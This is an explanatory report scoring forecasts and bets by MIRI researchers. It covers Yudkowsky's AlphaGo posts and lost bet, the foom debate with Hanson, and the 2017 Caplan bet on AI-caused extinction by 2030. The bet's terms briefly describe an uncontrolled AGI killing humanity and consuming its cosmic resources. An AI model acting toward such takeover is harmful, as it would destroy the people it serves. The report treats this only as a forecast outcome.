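# Scorable predictions and bets made by MIRI researchers since 2016

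## Who MIRI is and what makes a forecast scorable

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms people at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such an AI to share human values was a separate problem, now called alignment, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. It took its present name in 2013. MIRI says this research has not succeeded in time. It now expects the leading companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, calls human extinction the default outcome, and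 wants all AI development to stop until alignment is solved.

Yudkowsky is still MIRI's best-known voice. In 2006 he began writing blog posts on reasoning and AI, which led to LessWrong, the community site that has hosted much of the argument about his forecasts. Nate Soares left Google in 2014 to join MIRI and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rob Bensinger works on communications and helps write up the institute's position.

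In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reported that a podcast host asked Soares whether there was a better than even chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point." He has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years.

Few people can check the reasoning behind a number like that, so most rely partly on trust. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, thinks some deference is reasonable and that the forecasting record therefore matters, because someone who has been confidently wrong about technology before deserves less weight when he is confident again. The size of the number also matters to people who fund work against catastrophes. A commenter on Garfinkel's post calculated that if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone,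 preventing a pandemic that would also have killed everyone helps in only one world out of 10,000, so the money does 10,000 times less good than if AI posed no risk. If the chance from AI is below 50%, the money loses less than half its value.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to this way of judging Yudkowsky. Ngo argued that people who break ground in a new field will have mixed records, that people with clean records mostly have them because they never made a big claim, and that the point of deferring to a thinker is to learn which ideas to take seriously, not to copy his probabilities. This seems right about ideas, but Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and proposes to correct for that before deferring to him. A list of checkable forecasts is the obvious basis for estimating how large that correction should be.

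Soares's ten-year forecast can't be scored in time to be useful. If it comes true, nobody will be alive to score it, and if it doesn't, we won't know until 2036, which is too late for most of the decisions that depend on it. Forecasts about nearer and smaller events can be scored sooner. The LessWrong writer Jotto (2022) argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that forecasters who do well on three-year AI questions may still be guessing on thirty-year ones, but should have a better chance than people who do badly on three-year questions. Jotto was replying to people who said that short-range questions can't show how good anyone's long-range judgement is.

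In this report, a MIRI researcher is anyone who was on the institute's staff when they made the forecast, whatever their job title and even if they later left. Bensinger therefore counts, although MIRI's *Team* page lists him under communications. Outsiders who took the other side of a bet do not count.

The record starts in 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. MIRI says that in 2017 its leaders looked at the money and progress in AI and became more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. Forecasts from those years onward are mostly about the kind of AI that exists now, neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, whereas Yudkowsky had earlier pictured a small team writing the crucial program more or less by hand. Starting in 2016 leaves out his failed youthful forecasts of nanotechnology by 2010 and of a transhuman AI from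 his own team at around the same time. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky has disowned his pre-2003 work, which includes both forecasts. Leaving them out favors him slightly, and critics and defenders still argue over how much the earlier years should count.

### Four kinds of statement

A scorable forecast is a claim made before the event, with a deadline and a condition that an outsider can check. Many statements about the future don't meet this standard, and some exceed it. Suppose a city is building a tram line and people disagree about when it will open.

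One of them says, "There is a 70% chance that the line carries paying passengers before 1 January 2030." This forecast gives a probability and a deadline. The words "carries paying passengers" are its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. Without them, people could disagree about whether a test run in December 2029 counted, and nobody could settle the matter. Forecasts about AI are more prone to this problem than forecasts about trams. Jotto points out that even a carefully written question on the forecasting site Metaculus about artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work) had ambiguities that could have prevented anyone from resolving it. Jotto also doubts the common assumption that people will simply know AGI when they see it.

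Another says, "I'll put up 30 dollars against your 70 that it opens before 2030." The stakes of a bet imply a probability. Someone who stakes *s* to win *w* breaks even on average when the chance of winning is *s*/(*s* + *w*), which is 30% here. So the person who offers this bet presumably thinks the chance is at least 30%, and the person who accepts it presumably thinks it is at most 30%. The risk of losing money discourages careless claims, but the stakes show only a limit on what each side believes. The first bettor might think the chance is 35% or 95% and offer the same bet.

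"The tram will probably be running by 2030" has a date but no number. An outsider can mark it right or wrong in 2030, so it is scorable in that sense, but nobody can work out how much credit it deserves, because "probably" covers both 55% and 95%. Much of what MIRI publishes has this form. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. The next twenty years will show whether such AI arrives in that time, but readers can't tell from "moderately surprised" what probability the writers had in mind.

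Some people say only after an event that they saw it coming. If the opening slips to 2033, for example, someone may say, "I never believed that timetable." Jotto compares this to a financial pundit who constantly warns that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can say when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. However sincere the speaker is, only a dated post from before the event can be scored.

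### Comparing two forecasters

When two people have each put a probability on the same yes-or-no event, there is a standard way to say who did better and by how much. Take the probability that each of them gave to what actually happened, call these p₁ and p₂, and compute

log₂(p₁/p₂).

The result is how many more bits of credit the first forecaster gets than the second. A negative result means the second did better.

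Say Ana gives the tram a 60% chance of opening in time and Ben gives it 30%. If it opens in time, Ana earns log₂(0.60/0.30) = log₂(2) = 1 bit. If it doesn't, the calculation uses the probabilities they gave to that outcome, 40% for Ana and 70% for Ben. The result, log₂(0.40/0.70), is about −0.81, so Ben earns 0.81 of a bit.

The ratio inside the logarithm comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. A reader who trusted Ana and Ben equally beforehand, with no other evidence about them, should trust Ana twice as much as Ben after one bit in her favour, and four times as much after two. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the bits from a series of forecasts add up, provided each forecaster states a fresh probability as earlier results come in. The method also rewards honesty, because Ana expects her best score when she states the probability she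 actually believes.

The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily, which matters for MIRI researchers because critics accuse them of being too sure. If Ana gives an event a 99% chance, Ben gives it 90%, and it happens, Ana scores about 0.14 bits more than Ben. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 3.3 bits less than he does, because she gave the actual outcome 1% and he gave it 10%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

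A forecaster can win a comparison without having expected the event. Suppose that Ana had given the tram a 20% chance of opening on time and Ben had given it 5%. If it opens on time, Ana earns log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2 bits, although she thought it four times as likely to be late. If it is late, as both expected, Ben earns only about a quarter of a bit, because 95% and 80% differ much less in proportion than 20% and 5%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the stakes of his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky this way in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky had given the event 16% and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn one bit if it happened and Christiano would earn an eighth of a bit if it didn't.

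So whether Ana beats Ben depends on his forecast as well as hers. Someone who had said 50% about the tram would have beaten Ana by 1.3 bits on the same day. Where a forecaster has no named opponent, or a weak one, the second probability can come from a prediction market, a site where people trade on outcomes and the price of a "yes" works roughly as a probability. Manifold, which uses play money, comes up most in arguments about AI. Its prices on distant questions need some caution, because they can stay wrong if enough traders are reluctant to tie up their funds. A trader who commented on Christiano's post thought the market on the Olympiad question was badly mispriced but still complained that betting on it would lock up funds for years.

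A dated claim without a probability can't be scored this way, because it has no p₁. A money bet without stated probabilities doesn't give a definite score either. If Ana bets on the tram at a break-even point of 30% and wins, her probability was at least 30% and Ben's was at most 30%, so she could have gained anywhere from zero bits to a great many.

### Why one event settles little

Even when both forecasters give exact probabilities, one event provides little evidence about which of them is more reliable. Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won their bet, a reader who had given the two of them equal weight should give Yudkowsky double. A commenter thought that was far too strong and suggested a shift of about 5%. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice to readers. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by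 each person, while readers want to know whose general picture of AI is right.

Measuring calibration takes even more data. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often such events occur. If Ana is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely will happen. One tram line cannot test this, because a 70% forecast is consistent with what happens whether or not the line opens in time. Ten forecasts are not much better, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% about ten unrelated events will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time by luck. With a hundred such forecasts, luck typically moves the hit rate by less than five percentage points, so it becomes possible to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions tend to come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions tend to come true only 55% of the time.

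A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who learns that four in ten tram lines open on time, and then gives every line a 40% chance, will be calibrated but will have told the city nothing specific to any one line. This shows up in the logarithmic comparison over a long enough series, because a forecaster who can tell well-run projects from badly run ones will steadily gain bits from the person who always says 40%.

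Choosing which forecasts to count can distort a record as much as a small sample can. Garfinkel says that he picked out poor predictions of Yudkowsky's, and that a fuller survey would surely look better. An admirer could instead pick the good ones. Forecasts about AI also tend to be right or wrong together. Ten forecasts that all depend on whether larger models keep improving are closer to one forecast than to ten, and a forecaster who was right about that would do well on all ten. Christiano wanted a bigger portfolio of bets with Yudkowsky for a similar reason, and also wanted some in which Yudkowsky would call an event very unlikely. They looked for a clean disagreement of that kind but found none that would resolve before what Christiano called "the end of days".

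## Yudkowsky on AlphaGo and his bet on the 2016 match

In 2016 Yudkowsky bet on Lee Sedol, the top Go player of the previous decade, in his five-game match against AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind. They played that March, and AlphaGo won 4–1. Yudkowsky wrote about the program before, during and after the match, and people still disagree about how those posts reflect on his judgement.

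### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess programs had long beaten the best humans by trying out moves and replies, then scoring the resulting positions with a formula that counted pieces and a few other features. This didn't work in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so the possible continuations multiply too fast to search. Nobody had found a good scoring formula either, since a stone has no fixed value and a group that looks safe may turn out to be dead fifty moves later. Before 2015, the best programs only played like good amateurs, according to the Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

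DeepMind trained neural networks to do what programmers couldn't write down. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it first to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions, and then by having it play against copies of itself. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-played games, each labelled with the game's winner.

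A tree search ties the two together. AlphaGo follows one line of play after another from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the highest value of, in simplified form,

Q + c · P / (1 + N).

Here Q is how well the move has done in the lines tried so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but keeps trying them only if the results are good. When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end, and uses the average to update Q for every move along the line. After searching many lines, it plays the move it has tried most often.

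AlphaGo gets no extra reward for winning by a larger margin, so it chooses a move with a 95% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 90% chance of winning by thirty points. This became important in Yudkowsky's interpretation of the match.

### The post of 27 January 2016

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, and Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook the same day that it was one of the "signs that the remaining timeline might be short" that people occasionally asked him about. He wrote that Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and robotic cars were not such signs.

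Humans play Go largely by intuition, and Yudkowsky took that to mean that the brain's general-purpose learning methods work well on it. A single DeepMind design had already learned many different Atari games. If neural networks could now do something similar to human intuition in Go, he thought, perhaps human intelligence was "not that complicated" and existing algorithms had found some of its foundations. He added that deep learning itself might not be the method that gets to AGI.

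Nobody can score "might be short", but the post also contains a firmer claim, that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He attributed this claim to DeepMind's researchers, but they had written that experts thought the feat was at least a decade away. That was a common view, and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* also reported that the field had not expected such progress for another ten years or so. But a result close to the trend can still surprise experts who haven't been watching the trend.

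The best attempt to measure the trend comes from a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. The version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power explained about one of those stones. By these estimates, the January result was about on trend. The strongest later version was well ahead of it. Christiano first put the lead at about five or six years, then recalculated with a different rating scale and settled on about ten.

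Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones, because a measure chosen in hindsight can make almost anything look predictable. He considered the rise from good amateur to top professional in four years a huge leap. A forecast from before the event gave him some support. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolated the amateur programs' progress of about one rank a year and concluded that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. The claim of a ten-year jump was therefore doubtful for the program Yudkowsky was writing about, but roughly right for the whole AlphaGo project by the end of 2017, even by Christiano's estimate.

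Readers objected more to the inference than to the numbers. A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, thought the argument "proves too much". When programs first beat chess professionals, someone could equally have said that searching through combinations was the foundation of intelligence and that the rest was engineering. Go players don't use a different part of the brain from chess players, yet chess programs led nowhere near general intelligence. Ilya Shpitser, a machine-learning researcher who often argued with LessWrong's regulars, thought the result should make people expect human-level AI only slightly sooner. The chess comparison is a good one, but later developments have supported Yudkowsky's view more than the objectors', because neural networks became the basis for much more general systems and chess search did not.

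Yudkowsky also wrote that he had previously named a result like this as a warning sign "in private conversation". He may well have, but outsiders can't verify it.

### Programming as the next sign

In the same post, Yudkowsky suggested that the next thing to watch for might be, for example, "a similar discontinuous jump in machine programming ability", which would not reach human level but would let programs do things that people had thought impossibly hard for AI. He gave no deadline or probability, and "might be, e.g." commits him to very little. But he named an ability and described the shape the progress might take, and both can be compared with what happened.

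He chose the ability well. In 2016 a program that could read a description in ordinary English and write working code for it would have sounded far-fetched. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a language model further trained on public code, which could do this for short functions. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave it 164 small programming problems, and it solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt. GPT-3, a general language model from the year before, solved none. In early 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in online programming contests. By 2026 AI agents could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

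It is harder to judge whether the progress was sudden. Scores rose from 0% to 28.8% in a year, but Chen and colleagues also tested smaller versions of Codex, and the scores increased steadily with size from about 2%. The test was also new, so there was no earlier trend to compare these results with, as there had been in Go.

Later progress was extremely fast without any single step like AlphaGo's. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, the best model solved about 2% of the problems in October 2023. By late 2025 the best models solved about 80% of a hand-checked subset, and many models from several companies had scored in between. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long people need to do the tasks that models could complete half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months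 since 2019, in a fairly smooth trend.

Yudkowsky was right that programming would be an important sign, but apparently wrong that it would arrive as a discontinuity. He was arguing in that post that progress does not always follow smooth exponential trends, and METR's measurements are about as close to a smooth exponential as AI research has produced, even if a defender could say that going from 2% to 80% in two years feels like a jump to anyone who has to plan around it.

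### The lost bet

There is no known record of the Lee Sedol bet from before the match. Yudkowsky's first known public mention of it was in January 2017, in a comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017). He wrote that he had made two "multi-thousand-dollar" bets in 2016 and lost both, one against AlphaGo and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Both times he had sided with the superforecasters, who had the best records in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) confirmed that October that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

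No one has published the exact stake, the odds, the date or the name of the person who won the money. Without the odds, the bet shows very little about what Yudkowsky believed. If he put up $3,000 to win $1,000, he presumably thought Lee had at least a 75% chance of winning. If he put up $1,000 to win $3,000, he needed to think Lee's chance was only at least 25%, so he could have bet on Lee while expecting AlphaGo to win.

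Yudkowsky first mentioned a probability for the match in 2021, in discussions with Christiano and others. He recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee and that he hadn't disagreed. He cited this as an example of superforecasters doing badly when AI advances suddenly.

A reader checked and found that on 8 March, the day before the first game, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, a forecast that had been fairly stable since early February. Metaculus gave it 64%. The reader flagged Yudkowsky's claim as false and thought the error mattered because his argument depended on the result having been a surprise. If the forecasters were right and Yudkowsky was wrong, that would be a reason to trust forecasters a little more and Yudkowsky a little less.

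Yudkowsky replied that his memory isn't great in general, but that he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same, so he would be surprised to have got this so wrong. He pointed out that Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are open to anybody, and said he had meant superforecasters in particular. He linked to one superforecaster's comment from early 2016, which he thought he might have read at the time.

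That comment is still on Good Judgment Open, and it is even more pessimistic than he remembered. The forecaster started at 10% and went down to 5%. The forecaster argued that Lee held the highest professional rank and Fan Hui one of the lowest, so Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, but Fan had won two informal games against AlphaGo outside the 5–0 match. Chess programs had also taken nine years to go from beating an international master to beating Kasparov, and AlphaGo had five months. The forecaster ranked this among his five most confident forecasts out of about fifty, and thought Lee would probably win 5–0. Another user asked why DeepMind would offer a million-dollar prize and choose a date just over a month away if it expected to lose. The forecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into the company's actions. That looks like the main mistake, since only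 DeepMind knew how strong its program had become.

A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave 8% after, by his own guess, 45 to 75 minutes of thought. He knew that most people disagreed with him. He also admitted that part of the 8% was "playing the game", meaning trying to score well on the site, so it may not have been exactly what he believed.

These comments make Yudkowsky's recollection more plausible, but comments from two people don't establish a consensus. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) had 571 forecasters, and the public page gives no separate figure for the superforecasters among them. The page shows a final forecast of 98%, but this partly reflects the results of the first two games, because the question closed a few hours before the third, when AlphaGo already led 2–0.

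Another possible source of the 20% is an earlier Metaculus question, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), which asked about any professional and not about Lee. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that Metaculus users gave a program a 30% chance of beating a professional before the Fan Hui result came out, and 90% afterwards. A reader who defended Yudkowsky argued that it hardly matters if he misremembered which match it was, because a sudden advance had surprised forecasters in either case. This is a reasonable defence of his point about jumps, but not of his own forecast, because he bet on the Lee match and the Fan Hui result was already public by then.

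If Yudkowsky gave AlphaGo a 20% chance, he scored 1.7 bits worse than the open crowd at 65%, since log₂(0.65/0.20) ≈ 1.7. The superforecaster at 5% scored 3.7 bits worse than the crowd. These scores cover only one match, and Yudkowsky's relies on a memory from five years later, so they support only weak conclusions. His forecast was still a clear miss, even if respected forecasters missed too. It also fits oddly with his January post, which said that AlphaGo broke the trend. Someone who took that post seriously might have expected the program to keep improving quickly until March, and would have won a bet against him.

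### The essay written during the match

During the first game, when the result still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky tweeted that it would surprise him most "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five". He must have meant a 3–2 result, since nobody can win a five-game match by a margin of four. He reasoned that DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, and it would be quite a coincidence if the program happened to be almost exactly as good as Lee on that date. The match ended 4–1. Two evenly matched players would finish 3–2 in 62.5% of five-game matches, so the forecast was not trivial, although he gave no number and "surprise me most" is vague. It should count as a small hit, and people who list his AlphaGo forecasts tend to leave it out.

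He was less successful with a longer piece, written after the second game and posted while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, republished it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). Professional commentators had thought that the first two games looked even, or good for Lee, until AlphaGo somehow came out ahead. Yudkowsky suspected that they had never been even. Because AlphaGo only needed to win by half a point, he thought it might have been steadily raising its chance of winning in ways that no human could see on the board.

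The LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* contains some evidence for this. It quotes a guest in DeepMind's VIP room who saw the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, passing his phone around about three hours into the first game. The executives were smiling, while the commentators still didn't know who was winning. Lee resigned about half an hour later.

Yudkowsky then argued more generally that if a person thinks move X is best and a truly superhuman machine plays Y, we should conclude that the person has misjudged X or Y, not that the machine has made a mistake. He said that thinking you can spot an error of AlphaGo's would be like thinking you can see a profitable pattern in stock prices with the naked eye. "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes," he wrote. "Ha ha." He wanted this to illustrate that people should expect a superintelligent AI to achieve its goals,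 without expecting to understand how.

Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis 2016), DeepMind's running account of the match, the commentators credit a brilliant move by Lee, move 78, and say that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79. AlphaGo then played some strange losing moves. The loss surprised other forecasters as well as Yudkowsky. On Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining*, they had given Lee only a 25% chance of winning at least one of the last three games.

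To his credit, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay within days, saying the loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" and that the seemingly even games might be a quirk of its search method. He also suggested there might be a "Kasparov Window", in which a machine is better than people in most ways but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and that this window might be wider than he had thought. He said MIRI hadn't been studying that kind of AI in much detail. He expected to know the truth "in a few years", when several bug-free, clearly superhuman programs would exist.

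Superhuman programs arrived quickly. An improved AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals around the start of 2017, and that May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0. In January 2018 a program from the Chinese company Tencent beat Ke despite giving him a two-stone head start. Professionals now study with such programs and trust the programs' judgement over their own in ordinary positions, so Yudkowsky was right about most of the moves that people had laughed at.

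He was wrong to think that the bugs would go away. KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, is much stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to find KataGo's weaknesses, and in 2022 and 2023 they reported winning more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their program is bad at Go, but it lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The amateur Kellin Pelrine learned this attack and used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Related attacks worked on other leading programs. KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, and in 2024 a follow-up study tried several defences, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

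Anyone watching one of these games could see the blunder, which Yudkowsky had said would not happen at this level. His revised view was much more accurate than the essay. The window in which a machine is superhuman but beatable was indeed wider than he had thought, and in Go it was still open at least eight years after the match.

The even-looking games seem to have had more to do with AlphaGo's goal, which was to win by any margin, than with superhuman skill. KataGo also optimizes for score, so it doesn't give away points when it is ahead, and it often wins by a clear margin. Yudkowsky had suggested something close to this in the essay, when he pointed out that a visible lead did not serve AlphaGo's goal.

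### AlphaGo Zero and Robin Hanson

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started from random play, used one neural network instead of two, and was superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to 0.

Yudkowsky took this as evidence about whether a single AI project could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, a question he had debated with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Both of them called such an event "foom". Hanson expected AI to grow out of a large economy in which many companies build specialised parts and trade them, with knowledge accumulating slowly in each field. Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design could make most of that unnecessary.

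AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. DeepMind had not needed to buy parts from the companies that sold Go programs. In two years, computer Go had gone from never having beaten a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest. Yudkowsky had always based his case for foom on AI that improves itself, but this progress looked like foom without any self-improvement. He conceded that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, and wrote that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

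Yudkowsky's point is more than an excuse for losing the bet, because the comparison with Hanson also depends on what Hanson expected. But Hanson had not given a probability for AlphaGo, so Yudkowsky supplied Hanson's forecast for him after the fact.

Hanson replied within days that he had never denied that simple tools could be superhuman at narrow tasks. Computers have long sorted lists better than people can, and linear regression, a simple tool, makes superhuman predictions. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. He doubted that it was the last one needed, or that any handful of simple tools would ever be enough, because most real problems take complicated combinations of them. The debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and he thought a Go program was almost no evidence for that. He had estimated that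 human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Some readers thought Hanson was dismissing evidence that should have counted at least a little, because DeepMind had removed a lot of complicated detail in AlphaGo Zero and got a better program. Others drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. During the 2016 match, a commenter in the *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* thread concluded that AI research was "more incremental and predictable than we thought", and that a sudden breakthrough in somebody's garage was probably not the main danger.

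Neither essay contains a forecast with a date and a probability, but parts of the disagreement can be checked. Yudkowsky suggested that if other companies couldn't build their own AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's special chips, DeepMind's private expertise, or both. But by May 2018 Facebook had released an open-source version that beat top professionals, and volunteers were training another on their own computers. DeepMind had published its method, which helped, but a lead of well under a year is weak evidence that one project can leave everyone else behind.

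Hanson's position has held up less well in other respects. "Centuries" now looks far too long, although he offered it only as what would follow if past rates continued. A commenter on his reply who leaned towards his side said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would move him strongly towards Yudkowsky. Large language models arguably provide that record, since they have gained a very wide range of skills mostly from more data and computing power. But they learned those skills from an enormous amount of human writing, so they fit Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge better than AlphaGo Zero did.

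Yudkowsky had anticipated this possibility, writing that the real world might contain many facts that people have gathered over centuries and that an AI can't work out by playing against itself. He thought relying on this assumption was dangerous, because an AI might be able to absorb all those facts quickly. He proposed writing the assumption down and watching for evidence against it, but he didn't say what evidence would count or set a deadline.

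## The 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan that the world ends by 2030

After losing money betting on Lee Sedol and on the presidential election, Yudkowsky asked Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, to bet against the end of the world. In January 2017 Caplan paid him $100. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. These terms don't imply that Yudkowsky thought extinction by then was about 50% likely, although they look like an even-money bet.

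### The terms

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of the $100 bet, and Caplan published them. Under them, the world has not ended if "there are still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". The word "biological" excludes uploads, meaning people who exist only as computer simulations of their brains.

Yudkowsky wins only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface and an AGI outside human control is spending most of the resources humanity could have reached in space on things of little value to people. A third party decides unclear cases, giving most weight to those resources, but Caplan wins outright if any biological humans remain on the surface. Yudkowsky would therefore still owe the money if an AI killed billions of people but left some survivors there, or if it took over every government and left the population alive.

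Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AGI under their own control to destroy the world, but not if somebody builds an AGI and releases it because they think that's a great idea. Yudkowsky said such a release would not surprise him. Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that everyone is living in a simulation or that a hidden AGI is fooling them. If Yudkowsky dies, his heir takes on the debt, provided the heir inherited more than $200 from him.

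So the bet has a deadline and clear resolution criteria, but no stated probability.

### Why Caplan paid first

A pessimist can't collect on an ordinary bet on extinction, because nobody would be around to pay. The optimist therefore pays in advance. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime, and pays back a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

The economist Garett Jones called this arrangement "uninsurance" in a 2012 Econlib post, because the seller collects the premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones thought $2 back for each $1 after a dozen years should be plenty if the pessimist put up collateral, and suggested perhaps $4 otherwise. Caplan accepted $2, adjusted for inflation, with no collateral.

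Jones thought the hard part was convincing the optimist that the pessimist would pay. Readers of Caplan's post raised the same problem. One thought the most important question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's risk of default was connected to his beliefs about AI. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to set aside $200 to pay a debt due afterwards.

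Yudkowsky had proposed a more elaborate version in 2007. In John_Maxwell's description in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, a person who expects the apocalypse in 2030 pays X dollars a year until 2020 to a person who expects it in 2020. If the world still exists in 2020, the second person pays back 2X a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would show when people expected the end. Robin Hanson objected that the prices would mostly reproduce ordinary interest rates, a flaw the Caplan bet shares, and Yudkowsky later accepted that the idea didn't work.

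### What probability the bet implies

Without interest, Yudkowsky ends up $100 ahead if the world ends and $100 behind if it doesn't, so he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. But he also has the use of Caplan's money for 13 years. If he can earn a real interest rate *r*, meaning interest after inflation, the $100 grows to 100(1 + *r*)¹³ by 2030. He owes $200 only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − *p*. He breaks even when

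100(1 + *r*)¹³ = 200(1 − *p*), or *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

| Real interest rate | Value of $100 after 13 years | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| about 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

It isn't obvious which row to use. In January 2017, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about half a percent above inflation, which gives a break-even chance of about 47%. Shares have returned about 5% a year after inflation over the long run, which gives a break-even chance of 6%.

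Even that range assumes that Yudkowsky's only alternative was to turn Caplan down, when he could have borrowed $100 from a bank. He would have to repay either lender only if the world survived, so his probability of doom doesn't affect which deal is better. Caplan's is better only if the bank charges more than about 5.5% above inflation. Someone with high-interest credit-card debt should have been glad to take Yudkowsky's side even if they had no worries about AI.

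Caplan understood this. He said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, and suggested that the point might be for two prominent people to put their predictions on record. A LessWrong reader later emailed Caplan about the problem and reported that Caplan replied that he knew all this and these were the best odds he could get.

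Raising the repayment to account for interest only partly solves the problem. Econlib's *Alien Bet* (2021) describes a bet in which Caplan and Hanson did something like this. Hanson paid Caplan $10, and Caplan promised $10,000, growing by 5% a year, if he ever became convinced that aliens had visited Earth during their lifetimes. With the same 5% growth, Yudkowsky would owe about $377 instead of $200, and someone who could earn 5% on the money would break even at a 50% chance of doom. But Yudkowsky would then be borrowing at almost 11% above inflation, so a pessimist who could get a cheaper loan should take that instead, however sure of doom he is.

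### Yudkowsky's reasons for betting

Yudkowsky explained his reasons for the bet in the comments on the day Caplan announced it. He was impressed by Caplan's winning streak, especially a bet that Donald Trump would not concede the election by a certain Saturday (Trump won the election, so he had nothing to concede). Yudkowsky wanted to save the world by combining Caplan's amazing ability to win bets with his own amazing ability to lose them. The terms required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred that the world not be destroyed.

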